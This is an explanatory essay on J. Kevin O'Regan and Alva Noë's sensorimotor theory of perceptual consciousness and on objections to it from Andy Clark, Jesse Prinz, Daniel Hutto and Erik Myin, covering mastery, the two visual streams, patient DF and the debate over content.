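# Critics of J. Kevin O'Regan's sensorimotor theory of consciousness

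## What does O'Regan's sensorimotor theory claim?

The sensorimotor theory is an account of perceptual experience, such as seeing a red wall, hearing a bell or feeling the softness of a sponge. J. Kevin O'Regan, an experimental psychologist in Paris, and the philosopher Alva Noë proposed it in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (2001), which appeared in a journal that prints other researchers' commentaries alongside its main papers. Their central claim is that perceiving is a skilled activity. A person sees by exploring the world with eyes, head and body, using a practical grasp of how movements change what reaches the senses. On this view, the experience consists in that exploration, which requires a brain, but the brain does not produce the experience inside itself.

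### The trouble with inner pictures

Vision scientists have usually supposed that the brain builds an internal representation of the scene, meaning an inner state that stands for the scene and can be accurate or inaccurate, as a map can. The visual cortex is an obvious candidate, because in parts of it neighbouring points on the retina (the light-sensitive sheet at the back of the eye) activate neighbouring patches of tissue. O'Regan and Noë accept that these cortical maps exist and contain information about the visual world. But they object that a cortical map is a pattern of physical activity like any other, and that nothing about it explains why its activation should be an experience of seeing.

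Other researchers had proposed extra ingredients to explain consciousness, such as rhythmic firing of neurons at 40 to 70 cycles per second or quantum processes inside neurons. O'Regan and Noë answer that even if the rhythmic firing matched consciousness perfectly, the problem would only have moved to "a deeper hiding place". They argue that oscillations occur throughout nature without consciousness, so someone would still have to explain why these ones produce it.

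This is a version of what the philosopher David Chalmers named the hard problem, the question of why any physical process comes with felt experience. O'Regan and Noë mostly use Joseph Levine's older term, the "explanatory gap", for the gulf between brain processes and the felt quality of sensations.

O'Regan and Noë also wanted to explain why experiences differ in the way they do. Red looks more like pink than like black, and seeing something is quite unlike hearing it. The traditional answer, which goes back to the physiologist Johannes Müller in 1838, is that visual sensations are visual because they travel along the visual nerves to the visual part of the brain. They find this answer empty because it doesn't explain what it is about those nerves, or about the calculations in that part of the cortex, that produces sights rather than sounds.

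### Sensorimotor contingencies

Their own answer is based on sensorimotor contingencies, which are lawful relations between a movement of the perceiver or the object and the resulting change in sensory input. ("Contingency" does not imply chance here, and some later writers prefer "sensorimotor dependency" to avoid that suggestion.) Some of these laws come from the sense organ. For example, the image on the retina goes blank when the eyes close. Other laws come from the object, as when a coin tilts and its outline on the retina narrows to an ellipse.

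The article's worked example is a straight line. When a person looks at the midpoint of a long horizontal line, its image falls as a great arc across the inside of the eyeball. When the person looks up to a point above the line, the image moves to another part of the retina and its curvature changes, so that it would form a curve if the retina were flattened out. The activity in the cortex changes even more, because the retina samples the scene densely at its centre and thinly towards its edge. While the person looks at the line, the active patch of cortex is fat in the middle and tapers towards its ends. When the person looks above the line, the patch becomes thin and banana-shaped, with much poorer information about colour. Yet the line still looks straight. On the traditional view, some mechanism must undo the distortion and send a corrected picture to another place in the brain.

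When the eye instead moves along the line, which O'Regan and Noë treat as infinitely long for simplicity, the line's image covers the same receptors before and after the movement, because an infinite line that slides along its own length coincides with itself. If *S* is that set of receptors and *f* is the wiring that turns retinal stimulation into cortical activity, then *f*(*S*) also stays the same, whatever *f* is. This would hold even for a person whose optic nerve was scrambled in an accident, or whose eye turned every straight line into a wiggle. The contrast between this lack of change and the large change when the eye moves away from the line marks the line as straight, however the brain encodes it.

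The example is idealised, since real lines end. It also still requires neural processing, because the nervous system has to register that the eye moved and that the input stayed the same. But it doesn't require a corrected inner picture. O'Regan and Noë extend this account to shape in general, which they identify with the whole set of distortions that an object's appearance would undergo if the object or the viewer moved.

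O'Regan and Noë distinguish the senses in the same way. When a person walks forward, the pattern of light on the retina expands, and when the person walks backward, it contracts. Blinks and eye movements drastically change visual input but don't affect sound. Turning the head changes the difference in a sound's arrival time between the two ears, while moving towards the source makes the sound louder and hardly affects its pitch. Touch has no point of view, since a hand can close around most of an object at once, and it doesn't depend on lighting. They hold that these contrasts make up the difference between seeing, hearing and touching. They point out that riding a horse feels different from riding a motorcycle, and that nobody explains this by a special essence of horse-riding.

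Some support comes from devices that feed a camera's output to a grid of vibrators on a blind person's skin. Users at first feel only the vibration, but many later report something close to seeing objects in front of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action-based Theories of Perception* (2015), early experiments found this only in users who controlled the camera themselves. This is what we would expect if users have to learn a new set of sensorimotor contingencies. But the finding also fits a more modest explanation given in the same article, that people who do not know how the camera is moving cannot extract any information about the scene from the vibrations.

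### Mastery and awareness

Obeying sensorimotor laws is not enough for seeing, since a camera on a swivel obeys many of them. O'Regan and Noë therefore add two layers to the theory, and most of the later criticism concerns one or the other.

The lower layer is mastery, the practical, unspoken knowledge of sensorimotor contingencies that they ascribe to perceivers. They illustrate this with a missile that homes in on an aeroplane. If the missile turns left, the target's image shifts right; if it slows down, the image shrinks. A working guidance system is "tuned to" these relations and steers accordingly, and in that sense has mastery of them. A faulty system may receive the same images but fail to use them properly.

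Mastery is meant to be know-how, the ability to do something, rather than knowledge-that, the knowledge that a statement is true. Degenaar and O'Regan (2015), in *Sensorimotor theory and enactivism*, compare it to riding a bicycle, which people can do without access to the details of what they are doing. Similarly, hardly anyone could describe how the image of a convex surface deforms as the eye moves across it. Yet new glasses make the world look distorted for a while whenever the head moves, which O'Regan and Noë take as a sign that the brain is attuned to laws that have just changed. They also write that brains "have extracted such laws", and this kind of language leads Hutto (2005), in *Knowing what?*, to doubt whether their account is as skill-based as they claim.

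A perceiver must be currently exercising mastery but need not be moving. O'Regan and Noë borrow an example from Donald MacKay, whose work was their main inspiration. Someone who holds a bottle still gets very little sensation from it, yet feels a bottle. They say this is because the person's nervous system is tuned to what would follow if the hand slid up to the narrow neck or down to the paper label. The theory is therefore about possible movements at least as much as actual ones, so the fact that people can see while sitting still does not count against the theory.

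The upper layer is the use of mastery in thought, planning and action. A driver deep in conversation uses mastery to steer, brake and keep a distance from the red car ahead, but may not notice that the car is red. O'Regan and Noë say that, for that aspect of the scene, such a driver is no different from an automatic pilot. The driver becomes aware of the colour if he or she attends to it, mentions it or lets it influence a decision. Awareness on this account comes in degrees, because a scene has countless features and only a few can bear on anyone's planning or speech at a given moment.

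This seems to conflict with most people's impression of seeing the whole scene at once. O'Regan and Noë reply by comparing that impression to the impression that a refrigerator light is always on, which arises because the light is on whenever anyone opens the door to check. Similarly, viewers can see any detail they wonder about with a quick eye movement. The world serves as an "outside memory" that they can consult at will, so they don't need a full copy of it in their heads. This idea led O'Regan and colleagues to the experiments on change blindness, in which viewers miss large changes to a picture.

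O'Regan and Noë compare the felt redness of red with the feel of driving a Porsche. That feel, they say, consists in how the car responds to the accelerator and handles corners, together with the driver's confident mastery of these responses. No single inner sensation makes it up. They argue that seeing red is likewise a set of things a person does, and that the extra inner quality some philosophers look for does not exist. They conclude that there is no explanatory gap. To the objection that mastery can no more produce a feeling than neural oscillations can, they reply that nothing has to produce it.

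### Causes and constituents

These claims depend on a distinction that critics return to repeatedly, between causal factors, which help bring experience about, and constitutive factors, which are part of what the experience is. Degenaar and O'Regan compare a causal factor to a scaffold, which builders may need to put up a stone bridge but which is not part of the bridge. Everyone agrees that movement matters causally to perception, since people turn their heads to see what is behind them. O'Regan and Noë say that the exercise of sensorimotor skill is part of the experience itself.

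The two are hard to tell apart by experiment. O'Regan and a colleague had observers learn to distinguish three unfamiliar symbols resembling Chinese characters, each of which vanished as soon as the observer's eyes moved. The observers needed hundreds of trials, and afterwards they often failed to recognise a symbol shown as little as half a degree from where they had learned it. Eye movements therefore greatly affect how people learn to see a new shape, but a critic can accept this and still call them only a cause, so the constitutive claim has to rest mostly on argument. O'Regan and Noë acknowledge that no experiment can directly verify their proposal, which they describe as a general framework, but they claim that it draws scattered results together and prompts new research.

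Ned Block argues that the theory's defenders mistake something that merely causes perception for a constituent of it. Gangopadhyay and Kiverstein (2009), in *Enactivism and the Unity of Perception and Action*, also find this criticism in other writers.

### O'Regan's version and Noë's

After 2001, O'Regan and Noë developed the theory separately, Noë in *Action in Perception* (2004) and O'Regan in *Why Red Doesn't Sound Like a Bell* (2011). They still share the basic idea but differ over what a perceiver needs, besides sensorimotor skill, to be conscious.

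O'Regan keeps the two layers. In the summary of his book that opens O'Regan and Block (2012), *Discussion of J. Kevin O'Regan's "Why Red Doesn't Sound Like a Bell"*, objective laws of interaction determine the quality of an experience, and a form of cognitive access makes that quality conscious. This access has two tiers. At the first, an absent-minded driver who stops at a red light is making use of the fact that the laws of red currently hold. To be conscious of the red, the driver must also have access to the fact that this is happening. In *The Explanatory Status of the Sensorimotor Approach to Phenomenal Consciousness*, O'Regan concedes that this formula caused misunderstandings and restates the upper tier as a wider kind of knowing: a person who is conscious of a sponge's softness also knows, in the background, of other things to attend to instead, such as the sound of the television.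 He likens this to "higher-order" theories, which hold that a mental state is conscious when its owner has a thought about being in that state. Sensations have a vivid presence that thoughts lack, and he explains this by further objective features of the interaction, including bodiliness and grabbiness. He sees no barrier in principle to a robot that feels.

Noë emphasizes understanding and the body. Touch is his model for all perception, and Noë (2006), in *Précis of Action in Perception*, argues that sensations present a world to someone only if that person implicitly understands how those sensations vary with movement. To this sensorimotor understanding he adds conceptual understanding, and he draws no sharp line between the two. He allows that the brain may contain representations, and even that perception may need them, but he rejects identifying perception with building an inner model.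 He also holds that perceiving as humans do requires a humanlike body. For consciousness to arise at all, O'Regan requires cognitive access, whereas Noë requires life. Bishop and Martin, in *Contemporary Sensorimotor Theory*, quote a 2013 email in which Noë says that "you need life to get the ball rolling".

An objection to one book can therefore fail to apply to the other. Noë argues in *Action in Perception* that people see a tilted coin's roundness by way of its elliptical outline, which they also see. Several philosophers reply that a tilted coin simply looks like a disc with one edge farther away. If they are right, Noë has to revise his account of shape. O'Regan does not, because his laws concern changes in sensory input and do not require anyone to see an ellipse first. An argument against higher-order access, on the other hand, applies to O'Regan's book but largely not to Noë's. Since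 many critics quote Noë's book and call their target "the sensorimotor theory" or "enactivism", a reader has to check each time which claim they are criticizing.

Critics raise three main questions about the theory. Andy Clark, a philosopher otherwise sympathetic to the idea that body and world shape the mind, asks whether experience depends on the fine detail of how people move or only on a coarser summary of it. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin accept that perceiving is an activity, but ask why it should require any knowledge of sensorimotor contingencies, even practical knowledge. A wider group of critics asks whether O'Regan and Noë, who fault other theorists for relocating the problem of consciousness rather than solving it, have themselves explained why skilled interaction with the world should feel like anything.

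## Does experience depend on the details of how we move? Andy Clark's objections

Andy Clark agrees with much of the sensorimotor theory. In *Sensorimotor chauvinism?* (2001), a commentary on the 2001 article, he and the philosopher Josefa Toribio endorse its picture of vision as active exploration but raise two reservations. One concerns the hard problem and involves a robot that plays ping-pong. The other, which they treat as more important, concerns how much experience depends on the details of the body.

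Many of the sensorimotor contingencies in the article are very fine-grained, such as the exact way an image shifts and bends on the retina as the eye moves. If these contingencies determine what an experience is like, even the smallest change in them should change the experience. Clark and Toribio imagine a being whose eyes jump from point to point slightly faster than ours, so that some of its sensorimotor contingencies differ from ours. Its experiences may arrive a little sooner, but would anything look different to it?

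Clark and Toribio don't know how to settle the question, but they see no reason to assume that the answer is yes. After all, two colours can differ physically without anyone being able to tell them apart. Sensorimotor chauvinism is their name for the view that every small difference in sensing and moving changes experience. The name recalls an older complaint in the philosophy of mind, that it is chauvinistic to reserve minds for creatures with brains made like ours. They ask O'Regan and Noë to show either that the theory avoids this view or that the view is true.

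### Does the reply work?

O'Regan and Noë answer that "the key issue here is level". Their example is the camera-and-vibrator device for blind people. In fine detail, the laws governing what its users feel are unlike those of vision, but at a coarser level some are the same, so O'Regan and Noë count using the device as a kind of seeing. Creatures with very different bodies can therefore have experiences that are alike to an important degree. But they add that where there are physical differences, the quality of experience must differ too. They say two creatures could share exactly the same sensorimotor knowledge only if their bodies matched in every detail, "at least in relevant respects".

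This reply answers a slightly different charge. O'Regan and Noë describe chauvinism as the view that only creatures with bodies exactly like ours can have experiences like ours, and vision through touch is a fair answer to that. But Clark and Toribio had asked about a tiny difference, and on that point O'Regan and Noë accept the consequence. They credit Clark and Toribio with rightly pointing it out, although Clark and Toribio had questioned it. O'Regan and Noë offer no evidence that the being with faster eyes would notice anything.

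They had a better answer in their reply to Ned Block in the same article, where they insist that experience depends on the perceiver's mastery of the laws and not on the laws alone. Someone who has just put on reversing goggles and someone who has adapted to them are subject to the same laws but have different experiences. By the same reasoning, a difference in eye speed too small for the nervous system to detect would change neither mastery nor experience. This would answer the objection, but it would also concede that only some of the details matter, and they would then have to specify which. O'Regan's version of the theory is compatible with this answer.

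According to Clark's *Pressing the Flesh* (2008), Noë accepts in *Action in Perception* that every difference in sensorimotor contingencies makes some slight difference to experience, but argues that differently built creatures can still have experiences similar enough to count as visual. Clark replies that this may turn out to be true, but he cannot see why it must be or how anyone could know it yet.

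### Three challenges to Noë's book

In 2006 Clark raised three challenges to *Action in Perception*. He made much of the same case at greater length in *Supersizing the Mind* (2008).

One challenge is to specify what a perceiver is supposed to know. Noë says that seeing a round plate from an angle involves seeing an elliptical "perspectival shape" and understanding how that shape would vary with movement. If the perceiver knows patterns in how things look, the theory is trivial, because a difference in how things look is already a difference in experience. If the patterns are in the stimulation of the retina, the theory is substantial, but it assumes without evidence that every small difference in stimulation affects experience. Locating the patterns in the cortex instead doesn't help, because the same question arises there. O'Regan's laws concern sensory input, so he avoids the trivial reading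 but has to defend the substantial one.

Clark also doubts that sensorimotor knowledge is more than a cause of experience. He accepts that brains probably learn a great deal by predicting their next sensory input from their current input and movement. But someone who has learned to recognise shapes this way need not repeat those predictions as part of seeing one. Their understanding of shapes may even lead them to ignore some changes in stimulation and exaggerate others. Clark makes a similar point about straight lines. The image of a straight line stays the same when the eye moves along it, and a brain may well encode straightness by encoding facts like this. Clark thinks this describes how certain brains learn about straight lines, but leaves open whether the experience of straightness consists in encoding such facts.

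A case from hearing supports this doubt. Noë explains our sense that a tomato has a far side by our expectation that moving would bring that side into view. Clark (2006), in *That lonesome whistle*, considers a child hearing the long wail of a steam locomotive for the first time. Towards its end, the wail sounds as if it has been going on for a long while. But no movement could bring its beginning back within earshot, and the child hasn't learned what to expect from steam whistles. Noë replied in correspondence that the child must either hear something like white noise or fit the sound into some pattern of sensory expectations. Clark remembers his own first steam whistle and says it didn't sound like white noise.

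O'Regan and Noë give part of an answer in their 2001 article. They say that people who have learned the general laws of hearing apply them to whatever later arrives through the auditory nerve. This could explain why people hear a new whistle as a sound at all, but not why it sounds long.

Clark's remaining challenge is a rival account, which he calls sensorimotor summarizing. On this account, conscious experience draws on little of the detail of sensing and moving, and keeps what is useful for planning and reasoning. A person choosing which of two cups to pick up needs to know roughly where they are and what they are like, but doesn't need a record of every shift in the retinal image. Clark still explains experience by skills, but these are skills of sorting, comparing, recognising and choosing. A creature with a different body might have all of them, and its experience could then be identical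 to ours. In *Is Seeing All It Seems?*, Clark (2002) had already sketched a theory of this kind, in which experience is linked indirectly to low-level sensorimotor detail.

### Seeing and reaching

The evidence for this account comes mainly from the psychologists David Milner and Melvyn Goodale. Visual signals leave the primary visual cortex along two main pathways, a ventral stream towards the temporal lobe and a dorsal stream towards the parietal lobe. Milner and Goodale propose that conscious seeing and visual memory depend on the ventral stream, while the dorsal stream guides movements towards objects that are present now. They compare the arrangement to a Mars rover. A human operator picks out an interesting rock on a screen, and the rover navigates to it on its own.

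Such a division makes good computational sense, because reaching for an object requires knowing its current distance and angle relative to the body, whereas recognising it means disregarding them. Clark's *Visual experience and motor action* (2001) uses the proposal to argue against what he calls the Assumption of Experience-Based Control, the idea that the contents of conscious vision typically guide our fine movements.

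The best-known patient, DF, suffered carbon monoxide poisoning in 1988, aged 34, which left widespread damage to her ventral stream. In one experiment, she faced a slot set at different angles. She could not turn a card in her hand to match the slot's angle, but when asked to post the card through the slot, she turned it to the correct angle as she reached. A healthy person of the same age could do both. DF said she could not see the slot's orientation, and she could not do the posting task at all after a delay. By contrast, patients with damage to the dorsal stream can report the angle but cannot orient a letter to fit, and they do somewhat better if they act from memory after the slot is gone.

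DF is a single patient, and researchers still disagree about what her skills show. In 2012 Thomas Schenk reported that when she reached for objects she saw in a mirror, and there was nothing behind the mirror to touch, her grip no longer matched their size. Goodale's group replied that her grip does match as long as her fingers close on some object, even one whose size never changes.

The illusion experiment tested people with healthy brains. A disc ringed by large circles looks smaller than an identical disc ringed by small ones. In 1995 Salvatore Aglioti, Joseph DeSouza and Goodale built this illusion out of thin poker chips. They asked participants to pick up the left-hand disc if the two looked the same size and the right-hand disc if they looked different. The choice of disc showed what participants saw, and the gap between finger and thumb as they reached showed the size their motor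 system was using. Clark reports that the choices followed the illusion while the grip fitted the disc's true size.

Later studies have weakened this result considerably. In 2016 Karl Kopiske and colleagues tested 144 people in four laboratories and found that the illusion does affect grasping. They also ruled out the suggestion that the fingers were only avoiding the surrounding circles as obstacles. Clark knew by 2008 that some illusions affect action, and he attributed this to errors that arise before the two streams separate. But he still counted the disc illusion among those that do not affect grasping.

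He also cites a 2006 experiment with a hollow mask that looks like an outward-curving face. Participants who flicked small targets off the mask aimed at the targets' real positions.

O'Regan and Noë thought their theory fitted such findings, and described DF as partially aware, since she can use what she sees to guide her hand but cannot describe it. Goodale objected that nothing shows that she sees the shape at all. Clark sides with him and says that O'Regan and Noë confuse being visually aware of something with using visual information about it. This is a fair criticism of how they described DF, but O'Regan's account of the two layers doesn't depend on that description. DF could have mastered the relevant sensorimotor contingencies without being able to use that mastery in thought and speech, much like the driver who steers while deep in conversation.

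Clark's deeper objection is about how to explain the split. O'Regan and Noë say people become aware of something when their thinking and planning use the same mastery that guides their movements, whereas Clark says thinking and planning draw on their own representations. DF's case fits either account. An illusion that changed the size people saw but not the size they reached for would favour Clark. The disc experiment seemed to show this, but its weakness leaves him relying more on results like the one with the hollow mask.

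### Is movement only a cause?

The philosopher Jesse Prinz draws a harsher conclusion from the two streams. In *Putting the Brakes on Enactive Perception* (2006), he disputes seven lines of evidence in Noë's book and denies that vision and action are bound together as Noë claims. One of the seven is artificial vision through touch, which Clark interprets in purely causal terms. On his reading, the camera-and-vibrator device succeeds to the extent that it delivers the same broad information as the optic nerve at roughly the same speed. Moving the camera helps the brain organise that information, as moving about in inverting lenses does, but the movement need not be part of the resulting experience.

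Prinz's argument from the brain is more direct. He says there is no reason to believe Noë's theory if the areas known to encode the motor consequences of what we see play no part in visual consciousness. Noë would have to claim that the ventral stream also helps to coordinate action, and Prinz finds "absolutely no evidence" for that. In a reply, Barandiaran (2012) calls this perhaps the strongest of Prinz's claims that there is no evidence for the role of action.

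The claim is too strong, and Clark's own survey includes some of the evidence against it. DF can shape her hand to fit a tool but often picks it up by the wrong end, which suggests that the ventral stream normally helps to select the grip. The ventral stream also seems to help set the force of a grip, since in one experiment an illusion of size changed how hard people squeezed an object even though they opened their fingers to the right width. This evidence shows that the ventral stream contributes to action, but not that experience consists in sensorimotor skill.

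O'Regan and Noë can also reject the argument's starting point. They reply to other critics that their theory is about what vision is, not what it is for. Areas other than those that control the hand could also be attuned to how input would change with movement. On that reading, the evidence about the two streams neither refutes nor supports their theory. They would still need to show that the brain activity most closely tied to conscious vision reflects this attunement.

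### The creature in an upside-down world

Clark thinks the link between action and experience is sometimes more than causal. His demanding test for the strongest kind of constitutive link is that it should be impossible to imagine the experience staying the same while the relevant facts about the body or its possible actions change. He thinks a few cases pass this test.

Clark asks readers to imagine a creature that supposedly experiences the world upside down, yet never makes a mistake in moving through it and is too used to succeeding to be surprised by it. Its planning and imagination fit its movements as well as ours do, so it can plan a difficult climb up a mountainside and then make it. Clark thinks we cannot really imagine that the world looks upside down to this creature. If it always reaches, plans and expects things as though the sky is up, "upside down" no longer seems to describe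 anything.

The same reasoning applies to other spatial experiences. Clark cites Pete Mandik's observation that we cannot imagine hearing a sound as coming from a particular direction without knowing how to turn or point towards it. A paralysed person can have these experiences too, because dispositions to act are enough. The link between conscious vision and action is also compatible with the two visual streams, because it requires only that what we consciously see is tied to how we are disposed to act. Other brain systems may still control the hand's detailed movements.

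This concession gives O'Regan and Noë only limited support, because it covers orientation, location and the sense of being present in a place, but not the redness of red or the taste of chilli. It also does not depend on fine bodily detail, since a creature with differently shaped eyes could be just as good at climbing. The argument rests on what people can imagine, and a critic who thinks that experience could vary independently of all behaviour may not share Clark's verdict. Still, the example shows that a constitutive link between experience and action need not lead to sensorimotor chauvinism.

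### An extended mind with consciousness inside the head?

Clark is best known for arguing that the mind can extend beyond the brain. In 1998 he and David Chalmers claimed that a notebook can be part of someone's memory if the person relies on it much as others rely on what they remember. The philosopher Ken Pepper has asked whether Clark can hold this view and still maintain that consciousness is inside the brain.

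The difficulty is clearest where Clark discusses eye movements. He describes an experiment by Dana Ballard and colleagues in which people used a mouse to copy a pattern of coloured blocks on a screen. They glanced at the pattern both before and after picking up a block, which suggests that each glance collected only one fact, the colour or the position. Clark counts these glances as steps in the computation, like a computer looking up an address in its memory. A defender of the sensorimotor theory will ask why a glance can be part of solving a problem but not part of seeing.

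Clark can answer without contradicting himself. He is a functionalist: he identifies mental states by the roles they play, not by what they are made of or where they are. The notebook counts because it does the job of a memory. By the same test, a glance is part of an experience only if the experience requires that particular way of getting information, and Clark suspects that it doesn't. He suggests that a scene looks rich in detail because the detail is easy to get, and that many different routines for getting it could produce the same impression.

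This answer means that Clark has no general principle that confines consciousness to the head. He says only that models with two visual streams are compatible with experience depending "often (and perhaps always)" on local activity in the brain. If some experience required a loop through the eyes and the world, Clark, as a functionalist, would have to count that loop as part of what realises the experience.

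## Does seeing require knowledge of sensorimotor contingencies? The objection of Hutto and Myin

Daniel Hutto accepts more of the sensorimotor theory than Andy Clark does, since he agrees that sensorimotor contingencies determine what an experience is like. But he objects to the claim that perceivers must know these contingencies. O'Regan and Noë define vision as exploration "mediated by knowledge" of them, and Hutto thinks this phrase brings back the inner representations they wanted to remove.

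Hutto starts from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's 1949 distinction between know-how and knowledge-that. Ryle argued against the idea that skilled people consult rules and then apply them. People can apply a rule well or badly, so if every skill required consulting rules, applying those rules would require further rules, and so on without end. Ryle also predicted that some philosophers would keep trying to turn know-how back into rule-following. O'Regan and Noë cite Ryle as a forerunner, but Hutto thinks they make the very mistake Ryle predicted.

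### Brains that judge and conclude

Hutto first points to O'Regan and Noë's wording. They ask how the brain can "accurately judge" whether an object is stationary. They write that if the retina didn't signal a smear during rapid eye movements, the brain "would have to assume" that the person was perhaps hallucinating or dreaming. If the input didn't change dramatically when an object fell on the eye's blind spot, the brain would "have to conclude" that the object was a hallucination. Assuming and concluding both involve taking a statement to be true, which is knowledge-that or something very like it.

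Scientists often talk this way as shorthand, so the wording alone proves little. Hutto asks what the shorthand stands for. The natural answer is that the brain is tuned to sensorimotor laws, but he doubts that such laws guide anything. A falling rock accelerates at 32 feet per second every second, but nobody explains this by saying that the rock has mastered the law of gravity. The law only describes what rocks do. Hutto argues that sensorimotor laws likewise only describe what perceptual systems do, and that the greater complexity of these systems doesn't mean they follow the laws as rules.

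A missile is a harder case than a rock, because it corrects its course. Hutto allows that such reliable adjustment is a kind of attunement, but he doesn't see what calling it mastery adds. O'Regan and Noë say that even a broken guidance system has "a kind of ineffectual mastery" of its contingencies. Hutto asks why we shouldn't credit it with perfect mastery of different contingencies, the ones that describe what it actually does. We call it broken only because we know what its designers wanted.

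Organs have biological functions even though nobody designed them. These functions depend on what such organs did in the past that was beneficial. Lungs can fail because they are damaged or have been removed from the body, and neither failure is due to a lack of knowledge. Hutto thinks perceptual systems can fail in the same way.

O'Regan and Noë had partly anticipated this objection. They wrote that mastery makes sense only relative to a system's purpose in its usual setting, and that the same missile would need to make scary lunges if it were a fairground attraction. The purpose therefore determines which laws count as the right ones. But this also supports Hutto, because the standard of success comes from the purpose rather than from anything the missile knows.

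### Three versions of one sentence

O'Regan and Noë don't think the brain's mastery is enough for experience, which they treat as something the whole person does. Hutto therefore examines what they say the person knows. His main example is their claim that the feeling of seeing a stationary object consists in "the knowledge that" the object would shift one way on the retina if the eyes moved left, and the other way if they moved right.

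Read literally, knowledge of sensorimotor contingencies is knowledge that something is the case. To see a parked car, a person would have to know a truth about retinal images that few people could state and infants presumably don't know. People could learn such truths by reflecting on what they do when they look at things, but they would already have to be able to look at things. O'Regan and Noë themselves reject this reading, since they insist that the knowledge is practical.

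Hutto therefore rewrites the sentence to describe know-how. In this version, the person looking at the car knows how to move their eyes left to shift the car's image one way across the retina, and right to shift it the other way. This is no more plausible, because people move their eyes to look at things, not to shift images across their retinas. In a 2002 paper, Erik Myin and O'Regan compared perceptual skill to tying shoelaces. Hutto replies that people learn to tie their laces through training and can show someone else how to do it. Seeing develops over time, but nobody trains for it in the ordinary sense or can demonstrate how they do it.

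According to Silverman (2017), in *Bodily skill and internal representation in sensorimotor perception*, the underlying problem is that know-how is knowledge of how to do something, but a change that would occur in sensory input if the perceiver moved is not something the perceiver does. It is therefore unclear how anyone could have know-how of such a change.

In Hutto's own version, which removes knowledge altogether, having the feeling of seeing a stationary object consists in the fact that its image would shift in these ways if the eyes moved. Hutto regards this as uncontroversial, but it leaves out too much, because the image in a camera on a swivel would shift in similar ways if the camera turned. He adds that perceiving requires "a certain set of abilities", and these are the abilities O'Regan and Noë were trying to describe.

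### When expectations fail

Hutto then presents a dilemma. If seeing consists in having the right practical expectations, people should stop seeing when their expectations fail. But people are often surprised by what they see, so they can still see when their expectations fail. If poor mastery instead only makes experience different, a perceiver with any degree of mastery, however slight, could still have some experience, because there are countless ways to fall short of full mastery. Hutto concludes that mastery would then have no special connection with experience and would explain nothing.

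Inverting glasses provide a test, because wearers' expectations fail whenever they turn their heads. Myin and Degenaar write in *Enactive Vision* that the scene at first seems to move whenever the wearer's head does. Over the following days, wearers who can move about freely adapt, and the scene becomes stable again.

New wearers can still see, which seems to count against the stronger claim. But O'Regan and Noë can reply that most of the wearers' mastery still works. Blinking still blanks the image, and walking towards an object still makes it look larger. A theory of mastery therefore predicts disturbed vision rather than blindness. To refute the claim that seeing requires mastery, Hutto would need an example of someone who sees even though all their expectations fail. Everyday surprise is not such a case, because only some expectations fail.

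The same people also count against the other half of the dilemma because, as O'Regan and Noë pointed out to Block, the wearer changes during adaptation while the sensorimotor laws stay the same. Studies that keep the head still with a chin rest find very little adaptation, and perhaps none in vision itself, which suggests that wearers adapt by learning how their input changes as they look around. This acquired sensitivity explains something, even though it comes in degrees. Hutto's plain fact about eye movements is also not enough, since the facts stay the same while the experience changes.

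The remaining question from Hutto's argument is why this sensitivity should count as knowledge. Myin and Degenaar call it attunement and explain it by past interactions that have changed the organism. They compare it to a bird's wings, which suit the bird to the air without representing the air.

### Minds without content

Myin, a philosopher at Antwerp, had been one of the theory's defenders. Besides the 2002 paper, he wrote with O'Regan and Noë in 2005 about why sensations feel like something, and Hutto named him in his article as one of the people he was criticizing. Myin later joined Hutto in developing radical enactivism, the view that basic perception is an activity that involves no represented content or mediating knowledge.

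Hutto and Myin (2013), in *Radicalizing enactivism*, extend the objection from knowledge to content in general. A state has content if it presents things as being a certain way, so that it can be true or false, accurate or inaccurate. They hold that basic minds, including those of animals and infants and much of what adults do when they perceive and act, have no content. In their view, content appears only with language and other shared practices.

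Loughlin's *Sensorimotor knowledge and the radical alternative* sets out Hutto and Myin's main argument, the Hard Problem of Content. They argue that a scientific explanation of content has to start from something the sciences already recognise, and that the best candidate is information in the sense of reliable covariance. The number of rings in a tree covaries with the tree's age, so someone who knows this can work out the age from the rings. But the rings don't represent the tree as being that age. Brain states covary with objects in the same way, so covariance alone doesn't give them content either.

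Some philosophers add biological function to covariance, so that a brain state is about meat if its function is to help an animal respond to meat. Hutto and Myin reply that this explains why the animal responds to meat, but not why any of its states should be true or false. Noë, who otherwise disagrees with them, gives another reason to doubt the view. If an animal's ancestors lived on meat, they also lived on unspoiled meat, and evolutionary history doesn't settle which of these the animal's states are supposed to be about.

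If the argument works, basic seeing can't depend on knowing that an image would shift, because such knowledge has content. Practical knowledge might avoid this problem, but Hutto and Myin point to a remark in Noë's *Action in Perception* that sensorimotor knowledge is "the ground" of a perceiver's dispositions to respond to an object. They argue that if it grounds the dispositions, it can't simply be those dispositions, and they don't see what else it could be except a representation. This objection is to Noë's book, and O'Regan can say that mastery is the ability to use sensory input properly, and that nothing underlies it except the machinery that makes it possible.

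The argument against content has gaps. Roberts (2013), in *Radicalizing Enactivism*, a review with the same title as the book, finds the argument largely compelling but notes that it omits a well-known theory by Jerry Fodor, which adds conditions to covariance. He also complains that Hutto and Myin let language produce content without explaining how. Silverman points out that scientists could define "representation" as a certain kind of covariance, or treat content as a useful fiction. They could therefore keep using the term to explain behaviour, despite the failure to find real content in the brain. Matthen (2020), in *Debunking enactivism*, argues that without representation Hutto and Myin cannot distinguish cognition from other bodily engagements, such as wrestling with an opponent.

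This argument is a bigger problem for most vision scientists than for O'Regan because, like Hutto and Myin, he denies that experience consists in activating inner representations. It mainly challenges the consistency of his position.

### What would be lost without knowledge?

Noë (2021), in *The enactive approach*, replies that Hutto and Myin discard the part of the theory that explains presence, the way the world shows up for a perceiver. He says the perceiver's knowledge of the contingencies, "rather than the mere fact" that they hold, explains presence in cases such as the tomato's unseen far side. He suggests renaming the view "sensorimotor knowledge enactivism".

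Hutto and Myin argue that the processes underlying perception don't involve content, and conclude that the animal's experience has none. Noë also objects that this follows only if whatever an animal experiences must be represented inside it, an assumption that an enactivist ought to reject. On his reading, Hutto and Myin treat animals as robots that evolution has "set up to be set off" by stimuli.

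The gap is real, but Noë doesn't show that knowledge fills it. He describes sensorimotor knowledge as a matter of habit, which belongs to the whole animal even when the animal doesn't control or notice it. A habit acquired through past dealings with the world is very close to what Myin and Degenaar call attunement. The main difference is that Noë refuses to explain it in non-mental terms. O'Regan can't easily use this reply, because he thinks engineers could in principle build a robot that feels.

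Roberts raises a more specific worry about how people see stable properties, such as a plate's shape, even as appearances change. He thinks Hutto and Myin offer no replacement for the perceiver's grasp of how appearances vary. He also thinks they can't easily account for illusions, since an experience without content can't be inaccurate.

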